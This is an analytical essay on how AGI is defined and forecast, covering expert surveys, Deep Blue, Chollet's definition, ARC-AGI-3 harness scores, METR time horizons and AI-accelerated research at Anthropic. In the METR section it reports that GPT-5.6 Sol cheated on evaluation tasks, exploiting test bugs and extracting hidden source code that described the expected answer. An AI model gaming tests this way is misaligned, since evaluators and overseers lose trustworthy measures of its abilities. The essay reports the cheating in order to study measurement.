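| Who was asked, and when | What has to happen | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agree that an AI outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
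| Its superforecasters, same survey | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026: "weakly general AI" | One system passes tests of conversation, school knowledge, ambiguous sentences and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026: "general AI" | One system passes a harder conversation test, answers expert questions, programs and assembles a model | October 2032 |

The Metaculus dates come from the site's list of questions on 26 July 2026. Metaculus's definitions are the easiest to meet, since a system could pass a fixed set of tests and still be unable to do most jobs. This explains some of the gap between 2032 and 2050, but Alexander mentions that Metaculus users expected only one to five years between passing such tests and beating people at everything, so they are also more optimistic.

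The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, so it needs adjusting before it is compared with the other forecasts. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving by then. An overall chance of 50% therefore corresponds to a conditional chance of 62.5%, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. The experts put the conditional 50% point at 2050 and the 75% point at 2065, so interpolation gives about 2057 for even odds overall. The experts were also forecasting when most panellists will agree that AGI exists, which may be later than when it arrives.

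The definition that covers every task, including physical ones, has an earlier forecast date than the one limited to desk work. This would be impossible if everyone shared the same view of the future, because AI that can do every task can also do desk work. The forecast dates therefore depend at least as much on who was asked, and how, as on the definition.

### What the wording does

AI Impacts has measured the effect of wording directly. It asks most respondents about high-level machine intelligence, which means that machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others when machines could be built that do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. It has been much later every time:

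| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Nobody knows exactly why the answers differ. People asked about occupations first consider a few particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and may then think of others that seem especially hard to automate. "Every task" is more abstract, and respondents might leave out tasks such as comforting a child. In the latest survey, AI researchers expect machines to surpass humans in 2042 or in 2098, depending on the question.

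Asking for a year instead of a probability also changes the answer. In 2016, people asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving expected it sooner than people asked for its chance of arriving within a set period, such as 25 years, although both questions should lead to the same forecast. An analysis by Grace and colleagues implies that asking for a year shortened the expected wait by about 29%, for example from 40 years to about 28. Respondents' backgrounds mattered more. Those who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected it in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America.

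Small changes to a definition may have no visible effect on forecasts. A separate survey in late 2019 asked when machines would do "every or almost every task" that people can do now. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022) reports a 50% chance by 2060, practically the same as in 2016, although adding "almost" removes the hardest cases and should have made the date earlier. Respondents may have been answering a vaguer question about when AI would be as good as people.

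The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. It defined AGI loosely, as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person, including tasks it was not trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% think such a system already exists, 24.3% expect one within two years, and 19.4% expect one in three to five years. In total, 66% think AGI exists or will exist within five years. The sample is small, and 52.4% of respondents think AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. Since the 66% and the 52.4% add up to more than 100%, at least 18% of respondents are in both groups, and they must either expect the breakthrough within five years or have answered inconsistently.

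The newest prominent forecast is "AGI 2027", given without a definition. It is the final prediction for the coming year in the 8 October 2026 edition of the *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes annually. Each edition makes predictions for the next twelve months and grades the previous year's. In this one, Benaich counted two of the last ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, and required a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them. Lee asks how anyone will grade "AGI 2027".

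## When a goal counts as reached

Machines now do many things that seemed in 1960 to require intelligence, but people still disagree about what this shows. Much of the disagreement concerns one piece of reasoning:

1. People do a certain task by using a general ability, such as understanding or abstract thought.
2. A machine does the task.
3. So the machine has that ability.

A machine that does a task may not have the ability the task was meant to test, because it may do the task in another way. Similarly, a child who seems to read her favourite picture book aloud may have memorised it. Her parents can find out by giving her a new book.

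The reasoning also fails if people never needed the ability for the task. A clerk who quickly added long columns of figures used to look clever, but he was following a routine he had learned at school, and a mechanical calculator could follow a similar one. Adding was therefore a poor test of cleverness, even in people. Reading aloud, by contrast, is still a good test for a child who has never seen the book.

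The argument would work with the stronger premise that nothing can do the task without the ability. People often assume this without noticing, as "The Winograd Schema Challenge" does about resolving pronouns. The premise is hard to establish because nobody can list every possible way to do a task.

### Hofstadter's chess player

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program limited to chess would ever be able to beat every player. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. He believed that real intelligence depends on being able to step outside a system and look at it as a whole. He was also persuaded by Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess champion, who argued that the best players recognise kinds of position and that programs would never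 match them without this general ability.

Hearst was probably right about people, but Deep Blue became good enough through search to beat the world champion. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, called the prediction "thoroughly disproved" after Deep Blue's first match against Garry Kasparov in February 1996, even though Kasparov had won. He pointed out that the program couldn't explain what checkmate is or say whether a bishop on a black square would ever reach a white one.

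Davis still thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won by stepping outside the game and working out where the machine was weak. Davis added that even if a later program won, a reasoner who can abstract would remain far more creative and adaptable than one who can't. This claim is probably true, but if a later defeat would not count against it, Kasparov's victory was weak evidence for it.

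Hofstadter instead changed his view of chess. The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a *New York Times* report on the 1996 match, quotes him as saying, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He explained that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but that a machine can play chess without thinking deeply, just as one can fly without flapping one's wings.

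A year later, in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) used the same comparison to argue the opposite. He wrote that denying Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying an aeroplane really flies because it doesn't flap its wings. Hofstadter had compared winning at chess to flying and thinking to flapping, whereas McDermott compared thinking to flying. They agreed about what the machine did, but Hofstadter used "thinking" to mean a particular way of getting a result, while McDermott used it to mean the result.

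McDermott was answering commentators who said Deep Blue had no intelligence because it searched "blindly". He replied that any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into steps that are not intelligent, such as the firing of single neurons. Suppose a grandmaster unconsciously compares the board with 10,000 positions he has studied, and the right one occurs to him. People would call that insight, but if a computer did the same thing, they would see the laborious checking and call it blind.

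This is a good argument against dismissing a machine just because we know how it works. McDermott still called Deep Blue only a "little bit" intelligent, because it could not pick up a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. Narrowness is a better reason than blindness for doubting a machine's intelligence, because anyone can check for it by giving the machine a different task.

Hofstadter kept changing his mind. In a 2013 profile excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he said that Deep Blue's chess revealed nothing about how people play. In a 2023 interview on *Doug Hofstadter*, an episode of Kim's podcast, he described Deep Blue's victory as one of the first "unreachable goals" that machines reached. He had once expected machines to need hundreds of years to come anywhere near a human mind, but now he feared that they might overtake people in five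 or twenty years.

He also thought that at least some of what ChatGPT writes has meaning. In the 1960s he had written a program that produced random grammatical sentences, and concluded that its words meant nothing because they did not track anything in the world. He came to think that symbols have meaning when their use matches the world consistently over a long time. ChatGPT's use of words often matched the world in this way, so he felt he had to credit it with meaning, and therefore with ideas, thinking and some degree of consciousness.

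The step to meaning is the best supported, because Hofstadter was applying a standard he had discussed in his 1979 book, and he hated the conclusion it led to. The step to consciousness is much weaker, because a system's words could match the world closely without the system feeling anything.

### The AI effect

Hofstadter's change of mind about chess in 1996 is an example of the AI effect, the tendency to stop calling a task a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The best-known description is "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." The computing magazine Communications of the ACM printed this as a complaint by John McCarthy, but O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, found nobody attributing it to him before his death in October 2011.

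The idea is older. O'Toole found that in 1971 Donald Michie credited Bertram Raphael with describing AI as a collective name for problems that nobody yet knew how to solve properly by computer. In 1979 the historian Pamela McCorduck wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics said, "but that's not thinking".

Hofstadter's 1979 book attributes another version to the computer scientist Larry Tesler: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." On his web page, *CV*, Tesler writes that what he actually said, around 1970, was "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet."

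The version in Hofstadter's book is about the name of a research field. Fields do lose successful branches, with little harm. Programs that do algebra and calculus, for instance, began as AI and became part of the study of algorithms. Tesler's own version is about what people count as intelligence. He thought many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they decide that whatever a machine or an animal can do isn't intelligence.

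Tesler may be right about why people stopped treating chess as proof of general intelligence, but they were correct to stop, since Deep Blue could only play chess. McCarthy was disappointed by Deep Blue, which he considered a brute-force machine with no deep understanding of the game.

### Are critics moving the goalposts?

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) accuse some critics of "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism" for always predicting that machines will fail at whatever lies just beyond what they have achieved. The technology forecaster Paul Saffo half-joked about the same habit after the 1996 chess match, asking what "the new arbitrary measure" would be and suggesting playing go, or filling in a tax form without getting audited.

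The philosopher John Searle dismissed both Deep Blue in 1996 and IBM's quiz-playing program Watson in 2011 by the same standard, that a machine has to be conscious to have human intelligence. The problem with this standard is that no performance at chess, quizzes or anything else could meet it.

Critics can answer that people learn from a flawed test what they should have tested. Hofstadter wrote, in a remark reprinted by Quotewise, that each new step towards AI seems to show only "what real intelligence is not". A teacher who finds that a pupil has memorised last year's exam is right to set a new one. But it would be unfair to set a new exam every time that pupil passed and let everyone else keep their marks.

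Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, helps to explain why early tests were often poor ones. She lists four fallacies behind overconfident predictions:

- Progress on a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence.
- What is easy for people is easy for machines, and what is hard for people is hard for machines.
- A word such as "reading" describes what a program does. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a report on a workshop where Mitchell spoke, explains that people who use the word for a program that extracts information from text may come to believe that it reads as they do.
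- Intelligence is all in the brain, so the body can be left out.

The fallacy about narrow tasks applies the inference from task to ability to a whole field, treating progress on narrow tasks as progress toward general intelligence. Chess is a good example. Language models are a partial counterexample, because training them to predict the next word, which looks like a narrow task, gave them a wide range of abilities. It is therefore a mistake to assume either that narrow progress will lead to general intelligence or that it can't.

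Mitchell named self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as technologies that had proved much harder to develop than many people expected. ChatGPT appeared the following year, and driverless taxis now operate in several cities, but housekeeping robots are still unreliable.

Optimists can also change the standard, by lowering it. Herbert Simon had expected a champion chess program to search selectively, as people do. In 1996 he admitted that he had not foreseen the role of brute force, but he still called Deep Blue's play thinking because it combined brute force with selectivity, though in a different ratio from people. The word "selective" excludes very little if it covers both Deep Blue and people. McDermott gives Deep Blue's speed as 200 million move sequences a second, while Simon and his colleagues had once estimated that a person considers fewer than 100 positions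 before moving.

### Three checks on a new criterion

Three questions help to distinguish a correction from an excuse:

- Did anyone state the criterion before the result? A critic who names a test in advance risks being wrong. One who names it afterwards may still be right, but needs a new result to support it.
- Is there a reason for it apart from the machine's success or failure? Word association alone can answer some of the Winograd questions, for example, and this is a flaw in the test whether machines pass it or not.
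- Would people pass? If most people would fail, the criterion can't be a condition for human-level intelligence.

Hofstadter's 1996 view of chess does poorly on these checks. In 1979 he had ranked chess with music and literature as a creative activity. After computers improved at chess, he said that it lacked the emotional depth of music and writing, and that a computer that composed or wrote at an artistic level would be terrible. He had some reason to distinguish them, since a requiem expresses more grief than a chess endgame however well computers play. But he drew the distinction only after the programs had become strong, and hardly any human could meet the standard of composing at an artistic level.

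### Skill and learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, proposed a stronger revision in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He distinguished intelligence from skill, which he called merely its output. He defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience, and how far the tasks differ from what it has practised.

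Suppose two programs learn a new board game and end up playing equally well, but one needed 50 games of practice and the other needed 50 million. If they started with the same knowledge, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. He argued that with unlimited prior knowledge or experience, developers can produce a system that is highly skilled at any number of tasks but can hardly generalise, which a tester who looks only at final skill would not notice.

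A few months before the 2016 survey of AI researchers, a program beat one of the world's best go players. That win did not meet the survey's go milestone, which required a program to win with no more practice than the human players had.

Chollet's definition does well on all three checks. He published it before large language models were widely used, his reason for controlling for practice does not depend on which systems succeed, and he designed his ARC-AGI puzzles to be easy for people. He and his colleagues also apply the definition consistently when they replace old puzzles with new ones, because training on the old puzzles counts as experience.

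The definition still has problems. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is everything people mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the definition may be too narrow in practice, so that the benchmark measures aptitude for one kind of puzzle. Scores on ARC-AGI rose steeply in 2026. A high score is evidence of skill, but it is hard to tell how efficiently a model learned that skill without knowing how much similar material it had trained on.

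Efficiency may also be the wrong thing to measure for some purposes. An employer who wants a contract translated doesn't care how many documents the translator had to read first. Efficiency matters much more if the job will keep changing.

### A score out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to fix a target for what they called "a constantly moving goalpost". They defined AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They divided these abilities into ten components worth ten points each, and a score of 100 means AGI:

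| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 is more than a year old, so its score of 57% does not describe the best current systems. The score also doesn't mean that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI, because nobody knows whether the remaining 43 points will take as much work as the first 57. A model could also score 90% without being able to learn anything lasting from a conversation.

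The target was set before any system reached it, as the check on timing requires. The long list of signatories includes Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, who would find it awkward to demand something else if a model scored 100. The framework describes kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on the answers but also gives graders room to disagree.

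The components have a strong independent justification because they come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from over a century of research on tests of human abilities. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers had mostly debated general intelligence without using this research.

But the theory is based on how people differ. Researchers identify an ability by finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. An ability that nearly everyone has to about the same degree barely shows up in such data, though a machine might lack it completely. Common sense, for instance, is worth only two of the 100 points. The sample questions include what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. GPT-4 got both points, although Davis found in 2023 that no AI could reliably solve simple problems about coins and water.

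The most awkward result is that many people would not pass. Other sample questions ask for the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. Few well-educated adults could answer all three. A blind person would also lose most of the points for vision, and a person with severe amnesia would lose most of those for storing memories, yet both plainly have general intelligence. Human-level intelligence therefore doesn't require a score of 100, and the separate scores are more useful than the total.

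Hendrycks and colleagues say they are measuring "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". They leave out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge, so a perfect score would not fulfil Simon's forecast that machines would do any work a man can do.

### Has human-level intelligence arrived?

Four months later, Chen and colleagues argued that "by reasonable standards" there are already artificial systems with general intelligence (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Besides the Turing test, they cite a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, theorems proved with leading mathematicians, scientific hypotheses that experiments confirmed, and readers who preferred a model's literary texts to those of human experts.

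This doesn't contradict the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave, because the two groups use different standards. Hendrycks and colleagues require a machine to match an educated adult in every component. Chen and colleagues assume that people have general intelligence, and point out that people have it to different degrees. No person is good at everything, so it would be unfair to require that of a machine. A model that can't store new memories could therefore fail the first standard but meet the second.

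Their argument is strongest on the check about people and weaker on timing. Turing described his test in 1950, but no one could have applied "reasonable standards" as a criterion in advance. A list of successes doesn't establish what would have counted as failure. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the related worry that performance-based definitions may be so loose that existing systems trivially pass.

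The variety of tasks makes the inference to a general ability stronger than it was for chess. A machine that does twenty very different things is unlikely to have a separate trick for each. But a language model could use one trick for all of them, drawing on an enormous amount of human writing about similar tasks. Unfamiliar tasks are the best way to separate the two explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success at planning problems with meaningless names is some evidence for a general ability, at least within closed problems.

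One published reply objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as black boxes and compare only their outputs. According to the reply, people got the concept of intelligence from human minds, while engineers built language models and know the principle they operate on. McDermott argued in 1997 that knowing how a machine works does not show that it lacks intelligence, which answers part of this objection.

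Another reply came from a reader in a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026), who was less confident than Chen and colleagues. The reader accepted that some familiar objections no longer carry much weight, but was more concerned about what a system can learn without a body, whether it can understand emotions, and its lack of individual experience. Dreyfus had stressed the body decades before, so that objection was not invented as an excuse for language models, and people clearly meet the standard. But the objection lacks a test, because nobody has named in advance a task that a system without a body should fail.

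The difference between people and models justifies more caution about models' exam results. When a person passes a difficult mathematics exam, an employer can guess what else she can do, because many people have passed such exams and gone on to other work. The same guess is unreliable for a new model. In 2026, models could solve research-level mathematics problems but still failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

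## Why observers disagree about the gains of 2025 and 2026

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model, and the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on the same kind of games, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both scores are correct, and people have used them to support quite different conclusions. In many disagreements about recent AI, both sides likewise accept the same result but use it to answer different questions. The dispute over whether AI is speeding up AI research is harder to resolve because most of the best evidence is secret.

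### Two scores on one day

ARC Prize runs the ARC-AGI tests, which François Chollet began in 2019. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. For instance, if every enclosed shape in the examples turns yellow, the solver should colour the enclosed shapes in the new grid yellow. ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what the goal is before planning how to reach it.

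The ARC-AGI series is meant to measure how far current systems are from AGI, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The score therefore takes into account how many actions a player uses. About 500 members of the public tried the ARC-AGI-3 games, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it.

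According to ARC Prize, humans can solve 100% of the games, which makes 62.7% look poor. But in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Both figures can be right if somebody solved each game but the typical player got stuck on some levels or wasted actions. (Astra's scores come from a different, semi-private set of games, so they are not directly comparable with the 48%.)

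A score also depends on the harness, the software that manages a model's memory, tools and attempts during a test. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored only 7.8%, and OpenAI attributed the low score to two features of the official harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest parts. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarizes older material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games then rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

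ARC Prize tested Astra both ways. Its Standard harness treats every company's models alike and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the features OpenAI designed for Astra, which preserve its hidden reasoning and compact long conversations. The scores also varied with how much reasoning Astra was set to do:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
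|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. The best run with the adapter cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the best run without it.

Gregory Kamradt of ARC Prize had defended the plain harness before Astra's release. In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, he explained that his team was testing for AGI, so it did not want to put any human intelligence into the harness to help a model. OpenAI answered that its settings match the ones people use in its products.

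I think each harness suits a different comparison.

People who play the games remember their own reasoning, so the adapter gives the fairer comparison with people, and it contains no hints about the games. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. Scores from the two are often wrongly compared. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9%, achieved with the adapter, against Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison. On the standard harness alone, the score still rose eightfold, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

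People also disagreed about what a nearly perfect score would mean. OpenAI announced the model with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as reported in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Kamradt, quoted on OpenAI's launch page, credited Astra with "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". But ARC Prize declined to call it AGI. The foundation pointed out that the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most of life. It had also warned when it launched the test that a top score would not prove AGI, so nobody can fairly accuse it of changing the standard afterward.

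Gary Marcus accepted that Astra was probably a genuine advance. In a first reaction quoted by gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*, he also claimed it as support for his own view. Marcus had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and Astra had written such models in its notes. One note recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, the direction the player was facing, and that the player was carrying nothing, all of which McCarthy would have called fluents.

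The notes are good evidence for the symbolic researchers' belief that explicit descriptions are useful. They are weaker evidence for building symbols into a system by hand, because a trained network developed this notation by itself. The Standard harness also discarded everything except the notes, which encouraged note-taking. Astra scored higher when it could keep its hidden reasoning, and ARC Prize could not see whether that reasoning was symbolic.

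Marcus was much less friendly to the claim that AGI had arrived. When Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, made that claim on 6 September, Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agrees that Huang's claim sounded like marketing, but accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts because he had helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues and then appealed to ten tougher requirements from a bet. The accusation is only partly right, because Marcus made that bet with Miles Brundage in December 2024, long before Astra. But some of its requirements, such as making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, would rule out nearly every human.

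### How long a task a model can do

Optimists and sceptics can also draw opposite conclusions from METR's time horizons, depending on which success rate they cite. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports two horizons for Claude Opus 4.5. At a 50% success rate, the horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes, the longest METR had measured at the time. At 80%, it was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models.

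METR starts with over 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day. It runs the model on each task and fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. In a simple form, the curve is:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success declines. When t equals h, the chance is 1/2. For Claude Opus 4.5, h is 289 minutes and the 80% figure implies that k is about 0.58. The curve then gives these success rates:

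- A task of 2 minutes: about 95%
- 27 minutes: 80%
- 72 minutes: 69%
- 4 hours 49 minutes: 50%
- 9 hours 38 minutes: 40%

Success declines so gradually as tasks get longer that requiring slightly more reliability makes the horizon much shorter. The success rate that matters depends on the work. If a program can check the result and the model's failures are independent, four attempts at a task the model completes half the time give a 94% chance of at least one success. But if a job has five unchecked steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete about a third of such jobs.

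In June 2026, METR (2026) could not settle on a horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol even at 50%, because the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends on how these attempts count:

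| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. Leaving the cheating out left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval runs to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

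Counting cheating as failure makes sense for an employer, who wants the work done properly. But it may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Counting cheating as success may overestimate that ability. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals.

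Faulty questions can distort scores too. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, and a model solves one if its fix passes hidden tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A perfect programmer who hadn't seen the tests could therefore fail about 16% of the benchmark. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores. When scores levelled off near 80% in late 2025, partly because many of the remaining problems had faulty tests, an observer might have concluded that the models had stopped improving.

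### Faster programmers and finished software

In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial that sceptics still cite. According to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*, 16 experienced developers supplied real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for years. The researchers randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI for. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

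Most of those developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are now very old models. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that developers from the original trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, although both margins of error included no effect. METR suspected that the true gain was larger, because many developers did not want to work without AI and so kept the tasks they thought it would help with most out of the experiment.

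The 2025 result is out of date as a measure of speed, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of how fast they work. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. By October, staff in informal polls claimed to work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

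Even when a claim about one person's coding speed is accurate, the whole project may speed up by much less. Suppose coding takes 40 days of a 100-day project and AI makes it four times as fast. Coding then takes 10 days, but meetings, design and testing still take 60, so the project takes 70 days and is only about 1.4 times as fast.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He et al.) compared open-source projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor with similar projects that did not. The adopters added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the increase faded after two months. Warnings from automatic quality checks rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and those increases lasted. The study cannot rule out that projects adopted Cursor just when they were about to get busy.

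MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before. People still have to review the code and decide what is worth releasing, and users have limited time to try new programs.

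These results are compatible. Anthropic reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day, but says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. A sceptic can cite downloads where an enthusiast cites lines of code. A 30% increase in releases is still large for any technology, though much smaller than the gain most programmers think they get from AI.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

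In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". The same month, the futurist Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

Amodei and Naam disagree partly because they use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Naam distinguishes five types, from AI that makes human researchers more productive to a runaway loop that ends in superintelligence. He agrees that the milder types have begun, and Amodei's statement is true if it refers to those. Naam is sceptical about the runaway type.

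Naam relies mainly on OpenAI's data about its own research tasks. When a task would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models finished it without human help 86% of the time. He puts their 80% time horizon on these research tasks at about 15 minutes. Extrapolating from benchmarks would give GPT-5.6 Sol about four hours, or 16 times as long. OpenAI's tasks differ from METR's, as Naam admits, so the 16-fold gap is only a rough guide to how much harder real research is. He also notes that Anthropic's chart of its research work shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of tasks but completing none alone.

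Anthropic had also been cautious. Its safety policy sets a threshold that, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains, has two conditions:

- The company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research and not to more computing power or other resources.

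In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this point, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. It invited METR to check.

After 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before.

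METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the current acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled, that guess implies that Anthropic would be improving at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution.

METR's estimate of the speedup in Anthropic's progress ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different methods of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two explanations from METR for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than others are. METR also warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would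 make the later acceleration look bigger.

Outsiders could not have found this result, because part of it comes from internal models that Anthropic had not released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*) thinks that someone who looked only at public models could still have argued for a single jump, with Mythos, rather than a lasting change of pace. For this reason, Todd had judged in the spring that it was too early to tell which it was (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*).

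Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said publishing this evidence would help competitors go faster and make the risks worse. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. His reason is plausible, but readers still have to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

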